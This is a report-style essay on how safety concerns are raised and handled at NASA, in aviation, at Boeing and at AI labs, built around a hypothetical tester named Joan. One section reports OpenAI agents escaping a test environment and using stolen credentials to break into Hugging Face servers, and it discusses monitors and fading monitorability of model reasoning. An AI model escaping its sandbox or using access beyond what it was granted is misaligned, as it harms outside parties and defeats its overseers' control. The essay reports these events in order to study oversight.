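NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes how a dissent can rise level by level to NASA's Administrator. Saying that "the other alternative is better" is not enough for a formal dissent. Officials called technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, guide the dissent through the process. An employee with a concern would have someone whose job was to get them an answer, and wouldn't need to work out alone whom to email next.

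NASA cites numerous dissents that led to changes, but without a count of how many people filed and how many succeeded, we can't tell much about an engineer's chances. A formal process also isn't enough to make an organisation safe. NASA had plenty of procedures in 2003, but engineers still couldn't get a photograph of Columbia in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *CAIB Report* criticised shuttle managers and engineers for deferring to "layered and cumbersome regulations" instead of attending to the fundamentals of safety.

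### Confidential reports in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood air traffic control in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told their company, but there was no system for warning other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

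The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others send confidential reports to NASA about events they were involved in or saw. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system and gives people who report limited immunity from penalties. Analysts with long flying experience read the reports and look for hazards, but do not decide who was at fault. The system excludes accidents and crimes.

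Of the channels compared here, NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has the clearest record of heavy use. People filed 94,302 reports in 2017, more than 1,800 a week, according to the pilots' association AOPA. AOPA also credits the reports with leading to the rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical moments. NASA runs the system so that reports do not go straight to the FAA, which can punish pilots. Many pilots file to get immunity from penalties, according to AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports*. Reporting therefore reduces their personal risk, whereas in most workplaces it increases the reporter's risk.

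The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous flying is, and the reports are useful mainly for what they describe. A sudden increase in reports about one airport might come from a new hazard there or from a new inspector who hands out more penalties.

An AI lab could not copy this on its own, because it can't promise immunity from a regulator's penalties. An outside body could take reports from several labs and warn the others when, for example, a model got around a safeguard they all use. It would need secure storage and a way to remove details that expose a lab's secrets. Such a system would not help Joan within nine days, because it has no power to delay anything.

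### Boeing's confusing channels

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, Congress ordered an outside review of the company's safety culture. The review was nearly finished when a door plug blew off another 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, published that February, drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of documents.

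Boeing had several ways to report a safety concern, and employees didn't understand which to use or when. The company preferred Speak Up, a programme set up in 2019, but employees distrusted its promise of anonymity and would rather tell their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone systematically recorded and resolved the concerns managers heard. People who filed reports did not always learn the outcome. The panel saw Boeing focus on the "Speak" part of its slogan, "Seek, Speak & Listen", and hardly at all on the other two.

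The panel also found that the managers who set pay, decided promotions and disciplined staff might have to investigate safety reports, including reports from within their own chain of command. Some employees hesitated to report for that reason.

More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs and inspect work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had reorganised their management to protect their independence, which the panel thought an improvement. But managers could still punish them through pay or the rankings that decide who is furloughed, and some said their assignments had changed after they raised concerns. AI lab staff say they fear the same kinds of quiet reprisal, which persisted at Boeing despite federal oversight.

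The panel's evidence was mainly qualitative, so it is better for understanding how reporting went wrong at Boeing than for estimating how often it did. The panel also did not investigate whether better channels would have prevented any particular accident.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. According to Boeing's *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025), employees can now track their reports on a private dashboard, and the company no longer assigns a report to the filer's direct manager. As Boeing describes it, that rule would still allow a manager higher in the same chain to investigate.

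Boeing's Speak Up reports rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024, though Radical Compliance's *Boeing's Report on Speakup Culture* notes that Boeing did not disclose the number of reports. Some of the increase must have been a reaction to the door plug accident, because reports rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024, according to Boeing's *2024 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2024). But Boeing later said that reporting had nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, so people kept reporting well after the accident.

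In a separate 2024 survey, 8.9% of the employees who act for the FAA said they had experienced interference in the past year, down from 13.9% in 2022. About a third of those invited did not respond, and they may include some of the most fearful employees.

An allegation in a 2026 lawsuit would, if true, undo much of this progress. *Boeing fires senior pilot weeks after he reports manager to HR* (Romero, 2026) reports that a senior pilot alleges human resources forwarded his confidential complaint to the manager it was about, and that Boeing fired him weeks later. A court has yet to test the claim, but one such story can influence colleagues who hear it more than a new dashboard does.

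Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, does not rely on formal reports alone. He told a conference in November 2026 that difficult information usually comes out first on the factory floor, and that a company that watches only dashboards can lose touch with it (Reuters' *Boeing to stay close to factory floor for tough safety information* (2026)). This fits the panel's finding that employees preferred to tell a manager. The panel did not try to change that preference, but recommended that Boeing document and track what managers hear.

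### Matching the channel to the concern

AI lab staff will probably take most concerns to a manager too, so a lab should start with managers. A manager who hears a concern could briefly record it in a shared log, along with the answer and who gave it. The lab would then still have a record if the manager left, for example in a reorganisation.

A hotline suits clear breaches of the framework, because enough people usually know the facts for the reporter to stay anonymous. The investigator must be outside the chain of command of both the reporter and the accused. Employees who break a rule by accident, for example by leaving a model connected to the internet during a test, need something closer to the aviation system. They are more likely to admit it if the lab promises not to punish honest mistakes that they report promptly.

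Non-concurrence suits Joan's dispute about whether six days were enough. Everyone who ran the test would either sign the results or write down an objection, and the objections would go with the results to the people approving the release. Someone other than the head of testing would then choose two or three specialists to examine Joan's objection. The lab would need to give the specialists a short deadline, perhaps three days, and hold the release until they had answered.

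Executives might object that this lets any tester delay a product, but the short deadline and a requirement like NASA's for a sound rationale would limit such delays. A three-day delay is worth accepting if the model really can help someone make a biological weapon. The larger risk may be that testers sign whatever they are given because they fear having their name on a refusal. An annual garbled survey of all the lab's testers could check whether they had signed results they doubted.

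An engineer who wants his company to stop training larger models needs a channel that gets him an answer from its leaders, like the State Department's Dissent Channel. A garbled survey, in which a computer randomly changes some "no" answers to "yes", could show the leaders how many employees agree with him. If 1,000 people responded, the computer changed 20% of the "no" answers, and the results showed 44% "yes", then about 30% of respondents would really want the company to stop.

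## What happened to lab employees who took concerns up the chain?

Only a handful of named cases of lab employees taking safety concerns up the chain are public. Most of those employees lost their jobs, and their companies deny that raising a concern was the reason.

### Timnit Gebru's paper at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI. In 2020 she and several co-authors wrote a paper about the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. According to AIWI, she had her manager's approval before executives blocked publication. Google asked her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. Gebru said she would arrange to leave unless Google told her who had reviewed the paper and what they had said.

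In December 2020 Google replied to Gebru that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. She says Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that she had submitted it too late for a proper review. He may have been right about both, but missing references are easy to add, and Google didn't ask for them in either of its requests.

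The dispute led to an open letter with 7,000 signatures and a formal inquiry from Congress, and AIWI says it contributed to the creation of Google's responsible AI unit. The paper still came out in 2021, but Gebru did not get her job back.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. He wrote a memo warning that the company needed to better protect its model weights and research secrets against espionage, especially by China. After what he described as a major security incident, he sent the memo to the board. He gave this account in a 2024 podcast interview, which the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *OpenAI #8*.

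Aschenbrenner says that human resources gave him an official warning for sending the memo to the board and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive. OpenAI later dismissed him, mainly for a leak. Six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers after removing what he considered confidential. He says OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence in 2027 or 2028, which he considered already public. The company also called him "unforthcoming" because he couldn't remember whom he had shared the document with.

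He also says OpenAI told him it would have given him a warning instead of firing him if not for the memo. If that is accurate, the memo made his punishment harsher, which matters even if the leak was real. A company can discipline someone who reports a concern and also breaks a rule, but it shouldn't punish them more severely than others who broke the same rule.

Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not responded more than a week after the interview. In July 2024, an OpenAI spokeswoman told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised did not lead to his departure. She also disputed his description of the company's security. She said that before Aschenbrenner joined, OpenAI had dealt with the breach the newspaper was reporting on and told the board about it.

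OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner just before he would have received equity worth close to $1 million. He says the company offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused. Mowshowitz suspects that OpenAI chose the date to gain leverage over him, but the date alone is weak evidence of that. Aschenbrenner has said he could have been more diplomatic. Neither he nor OpenAI has made clear what the directors did with his memo, which an employee would most want to know before writing to a board.

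Daniel Kokotajlo, who later risked his equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, got a friendlier response. In 2023 he told chief executive Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, which Mowshowitz quotes from The New York Times, Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, though nobody had threatened him for raising the subject. Like the engineer at Joan's lab, he was concerned about the company's whole direction, which one sympathetic conversation was unlikely to change.

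### Shane Jones's tests at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, in his own time. In late 2023 he found that it could produce violent and sexualised pictures and reported this inside Microsoft. The company referred him to OpenAI, which made the underlying model. When he heard nothing back, he published an open letter, which he says Microsoft's lawyers told him to take down. He then wrote to members of the US Senate and to the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law.

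Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had internal channels for them. It never withdrew the product, but AIWI reports that some safety features have since changed and that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the problem. Jones is apparently the only person in AIWI's six named cases who still works for the company he criticised.

He had advantages that Joan lacks. The product was already on sale, so a reporter or a senator's assistant could type in a prompt and see the result. Image generation was not his job, so he was not accusing his own manager of anything. But two companies shared responsibility for the product, which made his case harder because each could leave the problem to the other. Someone who finds a fault in a model that her employer licenses from another lab could face the same difficulty.

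### Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team, in January 2026. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she has called false. She had opposed a plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT for adults, but OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

The evidence behind the allegation is not public, so outsiders cannot judge it. Her earlier objection is weak evidence of why she was dismissed. A head of product policy objects to launches as part of the job, so almost any dismissal from that role would come soon after an objection.

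### Two warnings before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, an online hub for AI developers, to get information for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

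According to The New York Times, two OpenAI employees told executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes an October letter to Altman in which twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, repeated this account. The lawmakers added that OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on August 31.

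This is the closest public parallel to Joan's situation. The two employees had a technical concern about testing, took it to people who could act on it, and heard that the release date took priority. Constantin does not report what happened to them afterwards.

Later evidence suggests that the two employees were right to want monitors. In late October OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitoring systems flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. A person could have stopped the agents in that time. But a replay is an easier test than a live event, because the people who built the new monitors already knew what the agents had done. The monitors that the two employees wanted might have missed the break-in. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI has since paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It built the new monitors only after the harm, so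 the employees' warnings may have had little influence on that decision.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who all worked on safety. The news became public on October 1. A week later, the three published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory bodies. Each also posted a short explanation online.

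| | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still writing |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-leader of a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |
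| Mikita Balesni | Alignment tests, and work with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Not stated in the letter | He removed sensitive details before sharing material, checked with his managers and understood that senior people supported the work |

Monitorability here means that people can read a model's written reasoning and spot signs of trouble. Balesni was trying to get several companies to commit to preserving it, which would have been hard to do without talking to people outside OpenAI.

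In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak says OpenAI told him why he was fired but never put the reason in writing. He says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests.

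OpenAI says the three broke its rules on handling information. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that on October 9 OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had found that they violated clear policies. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini's magazine, Fortune, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

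The three deny sharing OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. They also deny being the source of a September 1 article in The Information about a design that might make OpenAI's models harder to monitor. They say the leak damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits to such designs. They had also heard a rumour about a memo shared with the board, but OpenAI never asked them about it.

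Constantin passes on a report that OpenAI checked the employees' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. If this is right, their denial would be hard to check because the messages would have been deleted. The setting doesn't show that they shared anything confidential, since many people use it for ordinary privacy. An employee who talks to outsiders for work is safer using a channel that keeps records.

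### Were they dismissed for raising concerns?

Korbak and colleagues mostly defend their freedom to work with outside experts, which they consider a safety mechanism in its own right. They do not describe a particular hazard that they reported and OpenAI refused to fix, so the House Democrats' term for the three, "apparent whistleblowers", may not be right. Joan can therefore learn more from their case about what happens when safety work involves sensitive information than about what happens to someone who challenges a decision.

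OpenAI has tolerated a good deal of open dissent, which counts in its favour. According to the three, 394 OpenAI employees signed the "pacing the frontier" petition, so the company had plenty of others to choose from if it wanted to punish people for speaking out. But no company could fire 394 people at once, while it could dismiss three and frighten the rest. Wang, one of the three, had coined the term "pacing", and the other two had worked on the investigation of a very embarrassing incident.

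The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI's policies were clear. OpenAI says they were. The researchers say that the investigation was unprecedented and that the company was developing its policies "in real time". Outsiders could settle this, at least for Korbak, by checking dated copies of the policies.

A similar dispute arose in 2024, after current and former lab employees published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. Mowshowitz quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who criticised the letter, as saying that lab leaders had always let staff worry about AI risk in public, with "one red line" against sharing confidential information. Aschenbrenner and Balesni each removed what they thought was sensitive before sharing documents with outsiders, but Aschenbrenner's company later decided that he had not removed enough. A rule against sharing confidential information is little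 help to employees if they have to guess what counts as confidential and the company decides afterwards.

A lab could solve much of this by naming someone who must approve or reject a document within a day. Joan should get written approval before she shows her curve to anyone outside the lab. California's SB 53 would probably not protect her if she skipped that step.

### What has changed since the letter

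The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside safety auditors inside the company, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety groups. The board's committee had apparently not replied publicly by early December.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but it has not done so. On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The protocols cover discussions with employees and a way to resolve disputes.

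But many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme does not meet the promise. Altman made that promise before the dismissals, so the programme is weak evidence that the letter achieved anything.

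The House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and set a deadline of November 13. Those are the right questions, but a letter from individual members of Congress lacks the legal force of a subpoena.

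### How fair were the procedures?

The known facts allow only a partial assessment of each case against Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure.

| Case | Signs of fairness or unfairness | Missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gebru | Executives overruled her manager's approval, which suggests inconsistency. She asked for the reviewers' names and comments so that she could answer them | What the reviewers wrote, and whether Google treated other papers the same way |
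| Aschenbrenner | He could answer questions before the decision. On his account, the company punished him for using a legitimate channel | How OpenAI treated other staff who shared similar documents |
| Jones | Microsoft heard him but sent him elsewhere for an answer | Who judged his results, and by what standard |
| Beiermeister | Too little is public to say | Who investigated, what they found, and whether the complaint came before her objection |
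| The two who warned about monitoring | Executives gave a reason, but they had an interest in releasing the models on time | Whether anybody independent looked at the monitoring |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | OpenAI says it investigated thoroughly. The three say they never had a chance to answer the rumour about the memo, and Korbak got no written reason | The rules at the time, OpenAI's evidence, and whether the three could appeal |

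The best evidence about the dismissals would be whether similar cases were treated alike. Suppose 20 employees at a lab shared redacted documents with outside researchers last year, and four of them had also criticised a release. If the lab dismissed three of those four and only one of the other 16, the rule on documents would not explain the difference. If it dismissed people in both groups at about the same rate, the criticism probably didn't matter. An outside auditor could make this comparison without publishing names, but with so few people the result could be due to chance.

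In several of these cases, the public knows more about how the company treated the employee than about how it judged the concern. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Aschenbrenner was right about its security. Even if he did leak something, the model weights could still have been insecure. When a lab dismisses someone with an open safety concern, it should give the concern to someone else who knows the subject and tell the employee's colleagues that it has done so.

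### How an unexplained dismissal affects colleagues

Suppose Joan's lab dismisses a safety researcher and says only that he mishandled sensitive information. Joan is 80% sure that he did and that the dismissal was fair. In that case she would put her own chance of retaliation at 10%. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the lab really fired him for complaining, which would raise her chance of retaliation to 60%. Her overall estimate is

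q = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2

This is twice what it would be if she were certain the dismissal was fair. The rest of the decision rule keeps its earlier values (p = 0.1, B = 100, R = 50, e = 2, and no weight for conscience). With q at 0.1, reporting has an expected benefit to her of 10 and an expected downside of 7, so she speaks up. With q at 0.2, the downside rises to 12, so she keeps quiet, even though she believes her employer probably did nothing wrong.

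If the lab explained itself well enough to reduce her doubt from 20% to 5%, q would fall to 0.125 and the cost to 8.25, and she would speak up. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why even a lab that dismisses someone for a good reason should want people to know the reason.

Joan would also have to guess which behaviour to avoid. "Mishandled sensitive information" could mean sending test results to a competitor, opening the wrong email or being too candid with an evaluator the company had hired. If she can't tell which, she may stop doing all three, and the evaluator will learn less. Korbak and colleagues wrote that, after their dismissal, everyone at OpenAI was "left guessing where the line is". Wang took the message to mean that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next".

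The three have an interest in saying this, and no published survey shows how their former colleagues reacted. But interviews by Milliken and colleagues suggested that such stories can silence people who only hear about them.

A company can have good reasons to say little about a dismissal, because the details might be confidential, embarrass the person dismissed, or lead to a lawsuit. OpenAI might not be able to describe a sensitive document without revealing part of it, but it could still tell staff which rule applied and give invented examples of what the rule allows and forbids. It could also let an independent person read the whole file and report whether the evidence supported the decision. That would help staff who don't trust the company's summary, as long as they trust the person reading the file.

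### Do people report internally first?

AIWI found that people in all six of its named cases tried internal channels before going outside. Three of the six were Gebru, Jones and Kokotajlo. A fourth, Jack Poulson, spent about a month asking for answers inside Google about a censored search engine for China before he resigned. The other two were Frances Haugen at Facebook and Lukasz Krupski at Tesla, so not all six worked on the most capable AI models. AIWI relied on public information and did not ask the companies for their side.

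The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has found much the same among the larger group of whistleblowers it has rewarded. In several annual reports, it said that about three quarters or more of the employees who received awards had first gone to a supervisor or compliance staff. That figure includes people who believed their supervisors already knew, so the share who told someone must be lower. Most did not go straight to the SEC, even though they had a financial reason to do so.

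Half of Beri and Baker's notable whistleblowers went outside first, and AIWI's six cases are too few to settle the matter for AI labs. But the SEC's figure and the British advice-line study also suggest that most people raise concerns internally first, so an executive who reads about a hazard in a newspaper should ask who in the company had already heard about it.

AIWI identified 16 cases of anonymous reports to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026, six concerning OpenAI and five xAI. It says that in each case, internal channels for the concern did not exist, were inadequate, or were part of the problem, though not everyone had necessarily tried them. At xAI, the safety team did raise concerns internally about child sexual abuse material, and AIWI says the company did not act on them.

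One of the 16 closely resembles Joan's case. In April 2025, insiders said that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. They described an earlier model whose dangerous capabilities appeared only two months into a six-month test, and said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of models instead of the ones it released. A six-day test could miss such capabilities.

### The concerns that leave no public record

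The public record consists mostly of cases that went badly enough for someone to leave, sue or call a reporter. If the head of testing gives Joan more days, her score will either level off or cross the threshold, the lab will act on the result, and the only trace may be a line in a test log.

Suppose 200 employees at several labs each raise one concern in a year. The labs fix 80 of the problems and retaliate against 20 of the employees. Ten of the concerns reach the press, all of them unresolved, and eight of the ten employees who raised them suffered retaliation. Anyone who relied on the press would conclude that labs retaliate against 80% of people who raise concerns and never fix the problems. The true figures would be 10% for retaliation and 40% for problems fixed. An employee who believed the press figures would overestimate q, the chance of retaliation, and underestimate p, the chance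 that the problem gets fixed. Both mistakes would make her less likely to raise a concern.

The press would also have missed 12 of the 20 people who suffered retaliation, so public cases can overstate the rate of retaliation and still undercount the people it happens to. Some of the 12 may have signed agreements not to talk, and others may not want a future employer to find their names.

AIWI's selection of cases adds another difficulty. It reviewed more than 70 cases and published 22. It reports that all six named cases led to some change at the company, but people tend to remember the whistleblowers who achieved something. The changes also came after the employees had gone public, so they don't show that internal reporting works. Because the list covers only people who went public, it leaves out anyone whose manager solved the problem.

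Clear examples of an AI lab changing course because of an internal objection, without outside pressure, are hard to find. In one partial example, Korbak investigated why monitorability had dropped in OpenAI's Astra models. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". Researchers' evidence may have helped persuade him, and many companies would not admit such a weakness in public. But Korbak and colleagues wrote in October that monitorability was still getting worse.

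Labs could describe such cases in the risk reports they publish about their models. For example, a lab might report that two testers objected to the length of a biological test, that the lab extended it by five days, and that the score then levelled off. Outside assessors such as METR could also report these cases. If METR's staff can talk privately to the people who run the tests, they can ask who disagreed with a decision and what happened next, and publish the totals without names. Joan could then base her estimates on better evidence than newspaper stories.

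## Why do some employees resign or go public instead?

Suppose independent specialists review Joan's objection and side with the head of testing, and the lab releases the model on schedule. She still thinks six days were too few. She can keep arguing inside the lab, drop the matter, or resign. She can also tell the public what she thinks, whether or not she leaves first.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

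The economist Albert Hirschman set out the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation that people depend on gets worse, they can leave it (exit) or try to change it (voice). Voice includes both complaining to a manager and protesting publicly. Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes people slower to leave.

Loyal employees have more reason to speak up because they stay, and managers listen more closely if they think a valued employee might eventually leave. Some researchers raise their concerns internally for a long time before they resign. American Bazaar reports that Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, had disagreed with the company's leaders about priorities "for quite some time" before he resigned in 2024. He now leads safety research at Anthropic.

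But loyalty can delay speaking up as well as leaving. Joan may give her lab the benefit of the doubt about day six because she believes in it. Hirschman suggested that people who sacrificed a lot to join an organisation take longer to admit it is getting worse, though they then fight harder to fix it. A researcher who gave up an academic career for a lab, and told her friends it was the responsible one, has made that kind of sacrifice.

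A driver who dislikes one make of car can avoid its faults by buying another, but an employee who resigns from an AI lab is still exposed to the harm its models might cause, such as an epidemic. Hirschman observed that people in this position may stay to prevent the worst, and that staying seems more necessary to them as the organisation gets worse. A loyal safety researcher could therefore treat each alarming test result as another reason to stay.

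### Fairness against loyalty

*The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff* (Waytz, Dungan and Young, 2013) describes five studies testing whether loyalty holds people back from reporting wrongdoing. People who valued fairness more relative to loyalty were more willing to report. Writing about the importance of fairness also made people more willing to report than writing about the importance of loyalty did. The effect also appeared in an online marketplace where participants could report another worker's poor work.

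In another of the studies, 74 people described a time they had reported something unethical and 61 described a time they had kept quiet. According to the researchers in The New York Times, those who had reported used ten times as many words about fairness and justice as those who had kept quiet, who used twice as many words about loyalty. People tend to explain past decisions in flattering terms, though, so some who kept quiet out of fear may have cited loyalty instead.

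*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) looked for the pattern in a survey of about 42,000 US federal employees. Moral concerns helped to predict who had reported wrongdoing, even after the researchers accounted for organisational and situational factors. This is better evidence than an essay exercise, but the employees answered after deciding whether to report, so the survey can't show that their values came first.

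Both papers deal mostly with recognisable wrongs such as cheating and theft, but nobody has cheated Joan. She may also be torn between loyalty to her team, to her company and to the company's stated mission of making AI safe. The researchers suggested that organisations present reporting as loyalty to a larger group. That should be easier at a lab with a safety mission than at a restaurant chain, provided the lab doesn't also teach staff that the mission depends on launching before its rivals.

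### The Right to Warn letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former lab employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat reproduces the text. The signers asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay
- to set up a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
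- to support open criticism, including in public, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The fourth request is the most demanding, but the signers accepted that people should first try a company's anonymous process if it had an adequate one. They claimed the freedom to go straight to the public only while no such process existed.

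Six of the thirteen signers, four current and two former OpenAI employees, withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current lab employee who signed by name. The signers wrote that some of them "reasonably fear various forms of retaliation", without saying what each person feared. The obvious danger for the four current OpenAI employees was losing their jobs. The two anonymous former employees may have worried about their equity, because the company had only just said it would stop enforcing its exit agreements.

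OpenAI responded that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial" and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call*. The hotline met only part of the second request, since the signers also wanted a route to regulators and independent experts. OpenAI has since dropped the non-disparagement terms, which largely meets the first request. Its policy is still far from meeting the fourth, because it treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

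### Why numbers make signing safer

A letter with thirteen signatures leaves each person exposed. Suppose a company would punish three signers, chosen at random, however many there were. With n signers, each person's chance of retaliation is

q = 3/n

If retaliation would do Joan 50 units of harm, her expected loss from signing is 150/n, where n is the number of signers including her. Suppose she values signing at 10, counting both its possible effect and her conscience. She will sign if n is more than 15. A colleague on a work visa, who would suffer 200 units of harm, needs n to be more than 60.

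When people have different thresholds for how many others must act before they will, one person's action can lead others to act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) how much the outcome then depends on a few individuals. In a group of ten employees, the first might sign a letter alone, the second once one other person has signed, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten would sign. If the second person were slightly more nervous and also waited for two others, only the first would sign, even though the ten would hold almost the same opinions as before.

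A failed letter is poor evidence that staff are content, because people who agree with it may not want to sign first. An organiser can reduce this problem by keeping the names secret until, say, 100 people have signed, and deleting them if the total never gets that far. Everyone who signs still has to trust the organiser.

Acting as a large group protects employees less if the company can single someone out. The person who drafted the letter is easier to identify than the 900th signer, and a manager can find some other reason to act against either. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026. It says the dismissals had nothing to do with speaking out, but they may have made some of their colleagues slower to sign the next letter.

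### Pacing the Frontier

A much larger group signed a statement on July 28, 2026. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 names on the first day, and by September there were more than 1,300. If a company had picked three of the original signers at random to punish, each signer's chance of being punished would have been about 0.3%.

The signed statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that AI's capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to control them. It said competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to back international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

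Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Stan adds that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it.

For an Anthropic or OpenAI employee, then, signing meant agreeing with the company. A signature shows that the person holds the view, or at least doesn't mind appearing to, but it is very weak evidence that she would contradict her employer. Some people may have signed because their managers had. Those who signed early, before they knew which leaders would join, may have risked more, but the published list doesn't show the order in which people signed.

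A better sign of willingness to dissent would be signing a request for something the employer has refused to give. The Right to Warn signers made such a request, and no current OpenAI employee signed it by name. The engineer at Joan's lab could sign *Pacing the Frontier* in good conscience, but his managers wouldn't learn from his signature that he wants the company to stop training larger models.

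Some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and called for coordination to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

The statement was still useful even if signing took little courage. Schulman said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge". A thousand researchers might each worry privately while believing their colleagues don't. Once they have seen the list of signatories, each knows that the others worry and that the others know it too, so anyone who raises the subject in a meeting is less likely to seem odd.

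The letter may also have influenced the companies. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to it, while they investigated how their models had broken into outside systems. The break-ins alone could explain these steps, and OpenAI began training a more powerful model on August 28.

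### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. He said that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as careful. He urged other researchers to call for different conditions.

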